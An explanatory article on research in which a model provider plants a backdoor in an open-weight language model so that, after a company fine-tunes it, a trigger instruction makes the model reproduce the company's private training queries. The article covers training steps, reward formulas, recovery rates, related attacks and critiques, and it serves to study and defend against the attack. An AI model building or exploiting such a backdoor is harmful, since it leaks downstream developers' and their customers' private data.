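# Stealing fine-tuning data through backdoors planted in open-weight language models

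## What can be stolen, and what the attacker needs

Anyone can download an open-weight language model's trained parameters and train them further. Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many adapt an open-weight model with their own examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (ICLR 2026), showed that the maker of the original model can recover much of that private data. Before release, the maker trains a hidden behaviour into the model. Once a company has adapted the model and put it online, the maker sends it a particular prompt, and the model replies with questions from the company's training set. In the best result under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew in advance which opening words the questions used.

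Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model to build a chat service for its customers. It collects 5,000 examples of customer questions with the replies a good adviser would give, and trains the model on them. The insurer keeps the examples on its own machines and sends nothing to the model's maker. Outsiders can only type messages and read replies, so there is no obvious way for the data to leak. Below, "provider" means the model's maker and "downstream developer" means the insurer.

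### Fine-tuning, loss and memory

The technical name for the insurer's extra training is supervised fine-tuning. Each example has a query (what the user asks) and a response (what the model should answer). The training software joins the two into one text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token which really comes next gets a higher one. Formally, training lowers the next-token loss, which for a text of T tokens is

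L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T.

If the query takes up the first m tokens, the first m terms are the loss on the query and the rest are the loss on the response. Only the response terms train the model to answer. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective of supervised fine-tuning with the response terms alone. But according to Zhang and colleagues, several training frameworks, including Hugging Face's widely used TRL, include the query terms by default. A developer who keeps that default also trains the model to write customers' questions. Zhang and colleagues consider this the basis of the whole attack, so leaving the query tokens out of the loss is an obvious candidate for a defence.

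Training on a text can leave a model able to reproduce stretches of it, which researchers call memorisation, but the text can be hard to extract. In a pilot experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a public instruction dataset and then gave it 10,000 of the queries it had trained on. None of the replies matched the training response exactly. But when they took 100 of the examples and supplied the correct text up to each point, the model's top prediction for the next token was right 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy doesn't depend on memorisation, since a language model also correctly predicts many of the next words in texts it has never seen. The full replies differed from the training responses because early errors affect the text that follows. If the training response to a programming question starts with "def" and the model starts with "Here's", the rest of the reply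 tends to differ too.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Most backdoors tie the trigger to an output fixed in advance, but the one Zhang and colleagues built must produce outputs that the provider has not seen when it plants the backdoor. The provider uses its own data to train the model to answer a trigger prompt (the extraction instruction) by repeating a query from training. This behaviour must then survive the insurer's fine-tuning and carry over to the insurer's queries.

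### What the provider controls and what it sees

The attacker in this scenario is the model's provider, which has complete control over training before release, including the choice of training data, D1. It never sees the developer's private fine-tuning data, D2, and has no say in how the developer trains. Later it has only black-box access, so it can send prompts and read text replies but cannot see weights or probabilities. It also cannot send raw text to the model, because the service wraps each message in its own formatting.

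The provider also has to know which services run on its model. Developers often name their base model openly, and for those who don't, Zhang and colleagues describe a second backdoor that only identifies descendants of the released model. The provider must then send many prompts. In the realistic test, the attack sampled 2,000 replies for each first word it tried. Finally, the released model has to be good enough that people want to build on it.

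Anyone who re-releases an improved version of somebody else's model could carry out this attack, so the provider need not be a large laboratory. Zhang and colleagues took published models from the Qwen and Llama families and did only the last stage of training themselves, with 5,000 examples from a public dataset. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, point out that the hosting site Hugging Face held over 500,000 models and that any registered user could add more. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PreCurious*, list ways a victim might end up with the wrong model, such as a mistyped model name or a break-in at the repository. A careful company would presumably avoid an unknown uploader, so a provider with a good reputation is more worrying, though it also has more to lose.

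### Why the queries are worth stealing

The attack steals queries but not responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that the queries are the more valuable part. Their example is a question that gives 5x − 3 = 12 and asks for 5x + 3. Anyone with the question can work out the answer, 18, but the question can't be recovered from the answer. Li and colleagues make the same point with the answer "42", which fits 1 + 41, 2 + 40 and a well-known joke by Douglas Adams. Someone with a good set of queries can have a strong model or paid annotators write the responses, and so rebuild a usable training set. The attack therefore differs from distillation, the practice of training a new model on an existing model's replies, which copies behaviour and requires the distiller to come up with the questions. Queries may also contain users' own words, so stealing them can breach privacy even if nobody trains on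 them.

How well the argument holds depends on the field. Li and colleagues think that instructions are often the more valuable half of the data in programming, where precise specifications are rare. In the code dataset they used, instructions averaged 183 words and answers 113. They expect the answers to be more valuable in medicine, because the expertise lies in the diagnosis and treatment, while descriptions of symptoms are fairly standard. An attacker who steals only the symptom descriptions from a hospital's training set and has a public model supply the diagnoses gets the public model's medical knowledge, not the hospital's.

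The thief could send the stolen queries to the hospital's own service. Judging by the pilot experiment on LLaMA-2, the replies would not reproduce the original text. Replies in that experiment averaged 0.146 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The service's replies might still convey much of the substance in different words.

### Earlier attacks

The idea of tampering with a pretrained model to learn about its fine-tuning data predates 2025. Three groups published versions of it in March and April 2024, and their main attacks all needed more from the fine-tuned model than its text replies.

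In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) recovered whole training inputs by editing a model's weights so that single neurons could each capture one input. Each of these neurons computes h = max(0, w·x + b) for an input x, with w and b set so that very few inputs make h positive. When one does, a step of gradient descent changes w by −η(∂L/∂h)x and b by −η(∂L/∂h), where η is the step size. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x exactly. If the model misclassified that input, which the design makes very likely, the same step also makes the neuron inactive for the rest of training, so later inputs don't overwrite the captured one. They recovered some sentences almost perfectly from BERT, an older text model, after it was fine-tuned to sort questions into types.

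To do this, the attacker must read the fine-tuned weights, which the insurer keeps private. Feng and Tramèr recovered an input through queries alone, but only from a small image network that accepts arbitrary numbers as input. A chat service accepts only text, so this method doesn't work on it. Zhang and colleagues describe the BERT attack as needing arbitrary numerical inputs, but in the original paper that requirement applies to the attack on the image network.

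*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, NeuroImprint, with the same division. In federated fine-tuning, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and send only the parameter changes to a central server. In NeuroImprint, the server is the attacker. It sends the organisations a small corrupted add-on module, with a separate neuron designed to capture each targeted training example, then computes the texts from the changes they return. Shi and colleagues report recovering 59 to 79% of the samples, although in one case, Qwen2-1.5B on a reading-comprehension dataset, they recovered 53%.

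They also measure similarity by meaning, not exact wording. With AdamW, the kind of optimiser used for most language-model training, one recovered passage begins "Beyoncy announced several hiatus beside hers music career". An attacker who can see the parameters change is in a far stronger position than one who reads chat replies, and a garbled paraphrase is worth less than a verbatim query. The percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, although they look similar.

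Wen and colleagues' attack tests whether the victim trained on a record the attacker already holds, such as a name with a phone number. This is called membership inference, and here it doesn't require access to the fine-tuned weights. For language models, the attacker trains the model to memorise the candidate records before releasing it. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of records in the private data, while its memory of the others fades, and the difference shows in the model's confidence scores. On a set of personal data, with a small GPT-Neo model, the backdoor raised the share of true members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 87.4%. The test is very effective, but it gives only a yes or no for each record and extracts no text.

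Liu and colleagues do recover text, from GPT-2 models fine-tuned on prose such as emails that isn't divided into queries and responses. Their attacker first trains the model on auxiliary data from the same source as the private data, which the insurer's attacker doesn't have. By default, there is as much auxiliary data as private data. The attacker later has the fine-tuned model generate many passages and ranks them by loss, which requires the service to reveal the loss. To target particular phone numbers and email addresses, Liu and colleagues used the victim's own emails, with the secrets masked, as the auxiliary data.

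In the attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary user of the service who has not tampered with the model. The attacker knows all or part of one half of each training pair and uses token scores to reconstruct the other half. Where the fine-tuned model seems unsure of a token, the method tries the second choice and compares the continuations with those of a base model. The need for scores is not much of an obstacle, since 13 of the 14 vendors they checked offered them or planned to. The prior knowledge is harder to get. Even in their hardest setting, the attacker starts with a quarter of one half of each pair, which an outsider would not normally have for a private dataset.

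Zhang and colleagues' attack requires none of these. The attacker sees only the model's text output and has no candidate records or sample of the private data, but still obtains whole queries verbatim. However, the attacker must control the model before its release.

### Extraction without a backdoor

If fine-tuning already leaves the queries in the model, the backdoor is partly unnecessary for someone who has the weights. Chat models process conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only in the later stages of training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the markers that open a conversation and the user's turn. The model then wrote a user's message and an answer, often very close to a real training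 example.

They did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, a model whose training data are public, and looked for the nearest match to each output. Comparing text character by character found almost no matches at the usual threshold, while comparing by meaning found at least ten times as many, by their conservative estimate. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The pair scored 0.986 when compared by meaning and 0.699 when compared by character. A competitor can still use these loose copies. When the group trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted samples instead of the original data, it did about as well on most benchmarks as the model trained on the original data, but clearly worse on instruction following (0.50 against 0.66).

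The method does not directly apply to the insurer's service, because the service inserts the markers itself and always puts a customer's text inside the user's turn. Barbero and colleagues limit their claims to open models for this reason, though they think imitating the markers may be possible on closed ones.

The backdoor gets around the obstacle by making the model write user-like text in the assistant's turn, which outsiders can read. For queries beginning with "Please", Zhang and colleagues compared what the model writes in the assistant's turn after the extraction instruction with what it writes when it continues the user's turn directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 for a fine-tuned model without the backdoor and 0.11 for one with it.

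## How the backdoor is trained and used

The provider starts from a base model, which may already have had some instruction training. It trains this model on D1, the provider's own queries and responses, and adds the backdoor in the same run. After the model is released, the insurer fine-tunes it on D2 and puts it online. The provider then sends it the extraction instruction as an ordinary customer.

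Zhang and colleagues acted as both the attacker and the developer who fine-tunes the model in their experiments. For D1, they took 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. For D2, they took 5,000 examples from either Dolly, another general collection, or a dataset that mixes financial questions with general instructions.

### The extraction instruction

The main version of the trigger is a plain English request to output, word for word, a user query from the model's training that begins with a particular word. The request includes instructions not to invent a query, add an answer or repeat the request. If no training query begins with that word, the model should reply with a fixed apology that names the word. The exact wording isn't essential, since Zhang and colleagues also planted the backdoor with a meaningless string as the trigger.

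By naming an opening word, the provider can control which training queries come back. Most chat services don't let a customer write the start of the assistant's reply, so the provider would have no such control if it simply asked for any training query. With an opening word, it can work through the training set in portions or target one kind of content, for example by naming the tag that opens a web page. Usable words are fairly easy to guess because few words begin most queries. Zhang and colleagues counted only 797 different opening words in 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a third public instruction dataset.

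### Supervised backdoor training

The provider turns D1 into training pairs for the backdoor. In each pair, the user's message is the extraction instruction with a word filled in, and the reply is a real D1 query that begins with that word. If D1 contained the query "Write a poem about the sea", the instruction would name "Write" and the reply would be the full query. The provider also picks common opening words that begin no D1 query and pairs the instruction for each with the apology. Zhang and colleagues used 4,432 pairs with real queries and 400 with apologies, and trained on them for three passes.

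Many D1 queries share an opening word, so the same instruction has many correct replies. Call the instruction Q(w) when it names the word w, and suppose that n different D1 queries begin with w. Supervised fine-tuning lowers

−Σ log p(x_i | Q(w)), summed over i = 1, …, n,

and this sum is smallest when the model gives each of the n queries a probability of 1/n. So the training pushes the model to spread its replies over all the queries that begin with w. That suits a thief who will sample thousands of replies and wants them to differ.

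Training on these pairs alone could damage the model's ability to answer questions, so Zhang and colleagues mixed in ordinary D1 examples. They tested four models with and without the backdoor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each backdoored version scored within one point of the version without a backdoor. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, each backdoored version scored higher than the version without one.

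The ordinary examples probably help the model learn the backdoor too. They put D1 queries in the user's turn, while the backdoor pairs put the same queries in the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss on all tokens, so the model learns to write the same sentences in both places during one run and may learn to connect the two.

### Reinforcement learning

After the supervised training, the provider can add a stage of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a formula scores them, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. When the instruction names a word that begins no D1 query, the apology scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. When the word is real, the software finds the D1 query x that shares the longest opening stretch p with the reply r, and computes

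reward(r) = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|),

where the bars stand for length in tokens. Suppose the first 8 tokens of a 10-token reply match a 12-token query. The reward is 16/22, or about 0.73. An exact copy earns 1. A reply that copies all 12 tokens and then runs on for another 12, perhaps by answering the question, earns 24/36, or about 0.67. A reply that goes wrong at the second token earns very little, even if everything after it is right.

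The partial credit is useful because GRPO learns from differences in score between replies in a group. If only perfect copies scored, every reply in most groups might get zero. However, the reward does not favour variety. A model that always gave the same D1 query for "What" would score perfectly, so GRPO could reduce the variety that supervised training had produced. In the extraction tests, GRPO helped some models and not others.

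Separate evidence shows that rewards of this kind can bring out memorised text. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the beginnings of documents and used GRPO to reward continuations that resembled the real ones. They did this to detect training data, hypothesising that a model can more easily reconstruct text it has trained on. With scientific papers from the training data of OLMo 3 7B, the average score for shared tokens in the same order rose from 35 under plain sampling to 60 under the better of their two methods. But with Wikipedia articles and Qwen2-7B, it fell from 42 to 33.

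Yin and colleagues also included the true continuation among the texts that could earn a reward. The provider can use GRPO to strengthen the model's tendency to copy queries, but it can't include the insurer's data among the rewarded texts, because it trains the backdoor before the model is fine-tuned on D2.

### Finding models built on the released one

Zhang and colleagues planted the second backdoor, which identifies descendants of the released model, by adding about 50 training examples that pair a nonsense message with a nonsense reply. A model that was never trained on the pair will almost certainly not produce the reply by chance.

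After fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected reply in 99% of 100 samples and Llama3.1-8B in 81%. The same models without this second backdoor never gave it. Even at 81%, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.19³, or less than 1%, so the provider can test a service with only a few messages. Extraction worked about as well with the second backdoor as without it.

### Choosing the opening words

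The provider doesn't know which words begin the insurer's queries, so it tests candidates from public datasets, starting with the most common. Zhang and colleagues compiled 1,386 words from 77,666 examples in UltraFeedback, Alpaca and Dolly. The top 15, led by "What", "Generate" and "Create", begin 55% of those examples. Dolly was also the private data in half of the main tests, so in those tests the list was not fully independent of the data the attacker was trying to steal.

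For each candidate word w, the provider samples N replies from the insurer's service. Let f be the share that consist of the apology and m the share taken up by the single most frequent reply. The score is

score(w) = α(1 − f) + (1 − α)m,

and the provider keeps the word if the score exceeds a threshold η. (The prose in the paper describes the first term as the share of apologies, but the formula uses the share of all other replies.) Many apologies suggest that no training query begins with the word. A reply that keeps coming back suggests memorised text, because invented queries would seldom come out identical.

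Zhang and colleagues set both α and η to 0.6. The condition becomes 0.6 − 0.6f + 0.4m > 0.6, or m > 1.5f. If 100 of 2,000 replies are apologies, one query has to appear more than 150 times for the word to pass. A word that draws no apologies always passes. If the apology is the most frequent reply, m equals f and the word fails.

This rule is difficult to pass for a word like "What", which may begin hundreds of different queries, so no single reply is frequent. Such a word passes only if the model gives almost no apologies for it. This seems to be a small problem in practice, since Zhang and colleagues report accuracy typically above 90% for the most frequent words in D2.

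They also tested the rule on a harder, balanced set of 100 real and 100 false opening words for Dolly. With the supervised backdoor, Qwen2.5-7B sorted 79% of them correctly. Accuracy was 71% when the rule used only repetition and 74.5% when it used only the share of apologies, so both signals contribute.

Raising the threshold η to 0.65 while leaving α at 0.6 cut the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted words that are real with the share of real words accepted, from 79.4 to 44.4. The score fell because the condition becomes m > 0.125 + 1.5f, so a single reply must make up more than an eighth of the total even when there are no apologies. Words that begin many different queries can't meet this requirement. Setting both values to 0.5 or both to 0.7 worked about as well as setting both to 0.6, because the constant disappears when the two are equal.

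Once a word passes the test, the provider samples many replies for it and treats them as stolen queries. Some are real and the model invented others, but the provider can't check which are which because it has no copy of the fine-tuning data, D2.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version without opening words. Its instruction asks for any query from training and leaves out the apology. This version recovered a similar share of the private queries overall, but it was much worse at producing queries that begin with a chosen word. They suggest using it when the usual list of opening words would fail, for example because a developer puts a random token in front of every query. A provider could combine the two versions.

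### Why the backdoor reaches data the provider never saw

The insurer's model produces queries from D2, so the backdoor does not simply store D1 queries. Overlap between the datasets can't explain this, because none of the Dolly queries and only 0.28% of the finance queries appear in D1. In one Dolly case, the instruction named the word "At", and the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B exactly reproduced a question asking which of five musicians was the singer, the drummer and so on. Without the backdoor, the fine-tuned model's replies to the same instruction included a question beginning with "What" and a sentence explaining blockchain, which reads like part of an assistant's answer.

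Barbero and colleagues showed in experiments that a chat model can write the user's side of a conversation as well as the assistant's. According to Zhang and colleagues, backdoor training teaches the model to respond to the extraction instruction by writing in the assistant's turn what it would otherwise write in the user's turn. In their account, fine-tuning on D2 then changes what the model writes as the user, so the same instruction makes it output the new queries.

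For this to work, fine-tuning has to leave the shortcut in place while changing the text it leads to. Zhang and colleagues say the shortcut survives because the extraction instruction looks nothing like the messages in D2, so fine-tuning has less effect on how the model responds to it. But if fine-tuning didn't affect that response at all, the model would still output D1. So the explanation also requires that the model use the same learned knowledge of queries in both turns.

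Their direct evidence is the comparison for the word "Please". The five words most likely to follow it in the user's turn, and in the assistant's turn after the extraction instruction, were:

| User's turn | Assistant's turn, with backdoor | Assistant's turn, without backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| give 0.30 | give 0.32 | give 0.42 |
| provide 0.16 | provide 0.17 | tell 0.12 |
| summarize 0.14 | summarize 0.09 | show 0.06 |
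| list 0.07 | describe 0.08 | provide 0.06 |
| write 0.06 | list 0.07 | summarize 0.06 |

With the backdoor, the assistant's turn is much closer to the user's turn, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falls from 0.61 to 0.11. Both models had been through the same kind of fine-tuning, so the backdoor is the likely cause of the difference.

This result is limited evidence for a general mechanism. It covers one opening word and only the word that comes next, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the user's-turn distribution by sampling from a model, not by counting words in D2. They report seeing the same pattern with several other opening words but give no figures. The result is consistent with a shortcut between the two turns, but they looked only at the model's outputs and did not trace a shortcut inside the network.

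The apologies are a further, weaker clue. The provider trains the model to apologise when given a word that begins no D1 query, but after fine-tuning, the apologies help show which words begin D2 queries. Fine-tuning may have changed when the model apologises as well as which queries it outputs. Some of the apologies' accuracy could also carry over from D1, since words common in one instruction dataset tend to be common in another.

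The recovery of D2 queries is better evidence, because the provider could not have planted them. If the shortcut explanation is right, the attack should fail when the developer leaves the query tokens out of the loss, because the model would not learn to write the new queries in the user's turn. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, extraction almost stopped.

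## How much data was recovered, and under what conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on Dolly or on the mixed finance dataset, which they call Finance. The baseline had no backdoor but went through the same fine-tuning and received the same extraction instruction.

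### How closely the outputs match

The easiest test for the attacker uses opening words that occur in the private data. For each word, the model writes ten replies, and a program compares each reply with the private queries that begin with that word. The score, called the match ratio, is the GRPO reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the mean score of the ten replies, then the best score, both averaged over opening words.

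| Model and private data | Unmodified baseline | Supervised backdoor | Supervised backdoor plus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 13.4 / 27.4 | 29.8 / 63.5 | 33.2 / 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Dolly | 18.7 / 33.0 | 49.2 / 81.3 | not run |
| Llama3.2-3B, Dolly | 11.6 / 23.5 | 25.3 / 49.4 | 25.1 / 54.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 14.4 / 29.8 | 43.3 / 81.5 | 38.5 / 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Finance | 18.6 / 31.6 | 40.9 / 71.6 | 43.5 / 74.9 |
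| Qwen2.5-32B, Finance | 23.7 / 38.2 | 47.6 / 76.5 | not run |
| Llama3.2-3B, Finance | 8.9 / 19.4 | 20.3 / 38.4 | 20.6 / 38.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Finance | 19.5 / 28.5 | 37.6 / 67.3 | 42.6 / 77.9 |

The backdoor roughly doubles or triples the scores. Within each model family, the larger model leaks more. GRPO has no consistent effect. It lowered Llama3.1-8B's scores on Dolly and raised them on Finance.

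The baseline scores above zero partly because unrelated questions often start the same way. In one Finance case, the private query was "Transfering funds from india to the us". The unmodified model scored 21 with a different question, about moving money from PayPal, that also began with the misspelled "Transfering". The backdoored model reproduced the private query exactly.

A match ratio of 29.8 is not the percentage of the dataset that the attacker gets, because the average gives a rare opening word with one query as much weight as "What" with hundreds. The same mean could come from three exact copies and seven failures, or from ten replies that each get only the beginning right. The first is probably closer to what happens. Zhang and colleagues plotted where the replies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, first departed from the nearest private query, and most departures came near the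 start. Each correct token narrows down what can follow, so a reply that gets past the first few tokens is more likely to be right to the end.

### The two headline figures

The query extraction ratio, the share of the 5,000 private queries that appear word for word in the outputs, is a more direct measure of how much the attacker gets. The 76.3% ratio, or about 3,815 queries, comes from the test in which the attacker doesn't know the real opening words. The attacker starts from the public list and samples 2,000 replies for each word that the scoring rule accepts. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidate words from 50 to 300.

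The paper reports a best recovery ratio of 76.3%, but its text does not name the model or dataset. The result probably came from Qwen2.5-32B or Llama3.1-8B, because the plotted results for Llama3.2-3B stay within 50% and Qwen2.5-32B clearly outperformed Qwen2.5-7B. With only 50 candidate words, the ratio already passed 50% in many settings. Adding more words raised it only slightly, and the outputs became less accurate on average.

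Recovery reached 94.9% for Qwen2.5-32B in a setting where the attacker knows more in advance, namely every opening word in the private data and how many queries begin with each. For a word that begins 30 queries, the attacker samples 30 × n replies, where n is the sampling ratio, set to 200 for this result. An outsider would not normally have the query counts, and Zhang and colleagues present the result as an upper bound.

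Both figures require a lot of sampling. Sampling 2,000 replies for each of 50 opening words takes up to 100,000 replies, and 300 words take up to 600,000, plus any the attacker uses to test the words. A sampling ratio of 200 on 5,000 queries takes a million. If the insurer's service allowed each account 1,000 messages a day, 100,000 replies would take one account 100 days or 20 accounts five days. The messages would also look odd, since they would all repeat the same plain English instruction of more than 80 words, with only the opening word changed.

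With only 15,000 samples, the attack still recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries, or about 1,980, from Qwen2.5-7B with the supervised backdoor. With a meaningless string as the trigger, it recovered 35.9%. The unmodified baseline yielded 5.0% according to one table and 9.1% according to another, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even the higher baseline figure is less than a quarter of the backdoored model's 39.6%.

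The 39.6% also allows an estimate of how many outputs were genuine. Suppose a share s of the 15,000 outputs are exact copies of private queries, which makes 3s copies per query on average. If the copies fell evenly and at random over the 5,000 queries, the expected share recovered would be

1 − e^(−3s),

and any unevenness would lower it. Setting this equal to 0.396 gives s ≈ 0.17. So at least about one output in six must have been an exact copy.

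### How much the attacker really knew in advance

Zhang and colleagues say they obtained the 76.3% with no prior information about the private dataset, which is not quite right for Dolly. Dolly has about 15,000 examples in total, so it probably supplied about a fifth of the 77,666 examples used to build the list of opening words.

Finance may have a similar overlap problem with Alpaca, which also went into the list. It was sampled from Finance-Alpaca, a published dataset that *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a combination of Alpaca and FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) lists 68,900 examples for Finance-Alpaca and 17,100 for a FiQA question set. If Finance-Alpaca contains that whole question set, about three quarters of its examples come from Alpaca.

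The 5,000 examples in the test probably contained less Alpaca data than that. Zhang and colleagues found that the 30 most frequent opening words from Alpaca and UltraFeedback alone begin 63.6% of the queries in Dolly and 44.3% of those in Finance. Those words should begin a larger share of the queries in a sample made up mostly of Alpaca, since 15 words begin 55% of the examples used to compile the full list.

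These two percentages are also the fairest measure of how well an outsider could guess the opening words, at least for Dolly, which was not used to choose the 30 words. An attacker using those words can recover at most 63.6% of Dolly and 44.3% of Finance. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say that the 50 most frequent opening words cover 88.5% of Dolly and 96.4% of Finance. Twenty more words from a public list could hardly raise the coverage of Finance from 44.3% to 96.4%, so the researchers may have chosen the 50 words by counting the most frequent ones in the private datasets.

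The attack doesn't depend on the list, however. With the same 15,000 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, it recovered 41.3% of the queries without opening words and 39.6% with them. An attacker could therefore target the insurer without guessing how customers phrase their questions. The overlap casts doubt on the exact value of 76.3%, but not on the claim that an outsider can extract a large share of the queries.

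Using public data as the "private" data may also have helped the attacker. Dolly and Finance-Alpaca both appeared in 2023, before the four models were released, so the models' original training may have included some of the queries. An insurer's customer messages, by contrast, would be new to the model. Earlier exposure probably explains little of the result, though, because extraction was poor until the model had been trained on the private data several times.

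### The number of epochs

Zhang and colleagues tracked the match ratio of Qwen2.5-7B, with the supervised backdoor, over ten epochs of fine-tuning on Dolly:

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten replies | 10.5 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 31.4 | 44.2 | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Best of ten replies | 22.9 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor and instead makes the model memorise the private queries better. But after only one or two epochs, the backdoored model scored below the 13.4 and 27.4 that the unmodified baseline reached after five. Its best-of-ten score then rose from 26.8 after the second epoch to 70.7 after the fourth. An insurer that trains for one or two epochs is therefore much less exposed than one that trains for five, which Zhang and colleagues call a common setting.

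This evidence covers one 7-billion-parameter model and ten replies per word. The query extraction ratio was not reported for short runs, so an attacker who samples thousands of replies per word might still find some private queries after one epoch. Larger models leaked more in the five-epoch tests and may also leak after fewer epochs. If a query occurs many times in the private data, as a standard customer question might, the model would train on it repeatedly even in a short run.

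The values at epoch five, 44.2 and 82.1, are also much higher than the 29.8 and 63.5 in the main results for what should be the same model and data. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on this. One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. By default, Hugging Face's training software lowers it steadily to zero over the planned run. If all the points in the table come from a single ten-epoch run, the learning rate was still at half its starting value after epoch five, whereas in a five-epoch run it would have reached zero. The model in the ten-epoch run would therefore have learned more from its first five passes. For the same reason, runs planned for only one or two epochs would leak less than the table suggests.

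### Changes to the fine-tuning and the data

Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Using LoRA barely changed the result for Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly (30.6 and 63.1) but weakened the attack somewhat on Llama3.1-8B, where the best-of-ten score fell from 81.5 to 72.0. Storing the fine-tuned weights at 8-bit precision, a common way to cut running costs, had no clear effect on the attack for either model.

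Safety training did not stop the attack either. Zhang and colleagues added to the Dolly data 1,000 examples of the model refusing attempts to get harmful answers. The success rate of such attempts on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 82% to 32% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 29% for Llama3.1-8B. But the added examples had little effect on extraction. Qwen2.5-7B's match ratios rose slightly, and Llama3.1-8B refused 11.9% of the extraction requests, up from 1.8%. When the researchers sampled 30 replies per word and kept ten that weren't refusals, Llama3.1-8B scored 44.9 and 82.6, slightly more than without the safety examples.

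The sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, matters more. Lowering it makes the average reply more accurate, but the model repeats itself more, so the attacker collects fewer different queries. Zhang and colleagues used 0.9 throughout their main tests. If a service fixes the temperature, the attacker has to accept the value the developer chose.

The paper also reports a test on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, to show that the private data needn't resemble the general instructions in D1. The printed table can't support this, because all 16 of its numbers are identical to those for the same models and methods on Finance. This is probably a copying error. An earlier version of the paper had Finance match ratios in a table labelled Dolly, an error the published version corrects.

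Another table has usable evidence on MATH. In it, Zhang and colleagues test DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to protect privacy. Without noise, the backdoored Llama3.1-8B scored 50.9 on average and 83.0 for the best of ten. Those scores are as high as on Dolly, so the attack seems to carry over to very different data. However, the table has no unmodified baseline, and competition problems share many stock phrases, which may explain some of the match.

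All the private datasets in these tests had 5,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size, so they can't say how well the attack would work on 500 examples or 500,000. In a larger dataset, more queries would start with the same opening word, so an attacker would at least need more samples.

### Passwords, keys and other random secrets

Customer messages may contain account numbers or passwords, and a developer's training data may contain API keys, which give software access to a paid service. Li, Zhou and colleagues at Nanjing University (2026) tested whether the attack recovers such secrets and reported a 0% success rate in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. They were comparing the attack with their own, which hides in the program code that comes with a model.

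They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for three tasks: writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. They inserted fake secrets, including API keys, phone numbers and email addresses, into the inputs, with about 170 for the coding task, 400 for the medical task and 850 for the email task. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, matching the share of naturally occurring private data they found in the email dataset. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered no secrets in any task.

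The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Li, Zhou and colleagues count a secret as recovered only if the output contains both the secret and a correct check code. Their own attack trains the model to produce that code so the attacker can tell real secrets from invented ones. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor produces no such code, so it would score 0% under this rule even if it output every secret. Li, Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they relaxed the rule for the comparison. They also don't report how they trained the comparison backdoor, how many replies they sampled or how many epochs they used. If their fine-tuning left the inputs out of the loss, the attack would have had almost nothing to extract.

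They explain the failure by saying that random strings don't follow from any natural phrase, so prompting with an opening word can't recover them. But they overlook that the opening word begins the whole query, and a verbatim copy of a customer's message includes any account number in it.

There are still reasons to expect a low rate. A model can often predict the next word of an ordinary sentence it has only partly memorised, but it can't predict the next character of a random key, and one wrong character makes the key useless. Emails and patients' descriptions of their symptoms also tend to be longer than Dolly's questions, so the model has more chances to make a mistake before it reaches the secret. The smallest model leaked the least in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and Li, Zhou and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family. The result from Li, Zhou and colleagues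 gives reason to doubt that the attack reliably recovers keys and passwords, but a fair test would count every correct secret, with or without a check code, and report how much the attacker sampled.

Both groups worked with models they had tampered with themselves, and neither reports finding a publicly released model that contains this backdoor.

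## Which defences work

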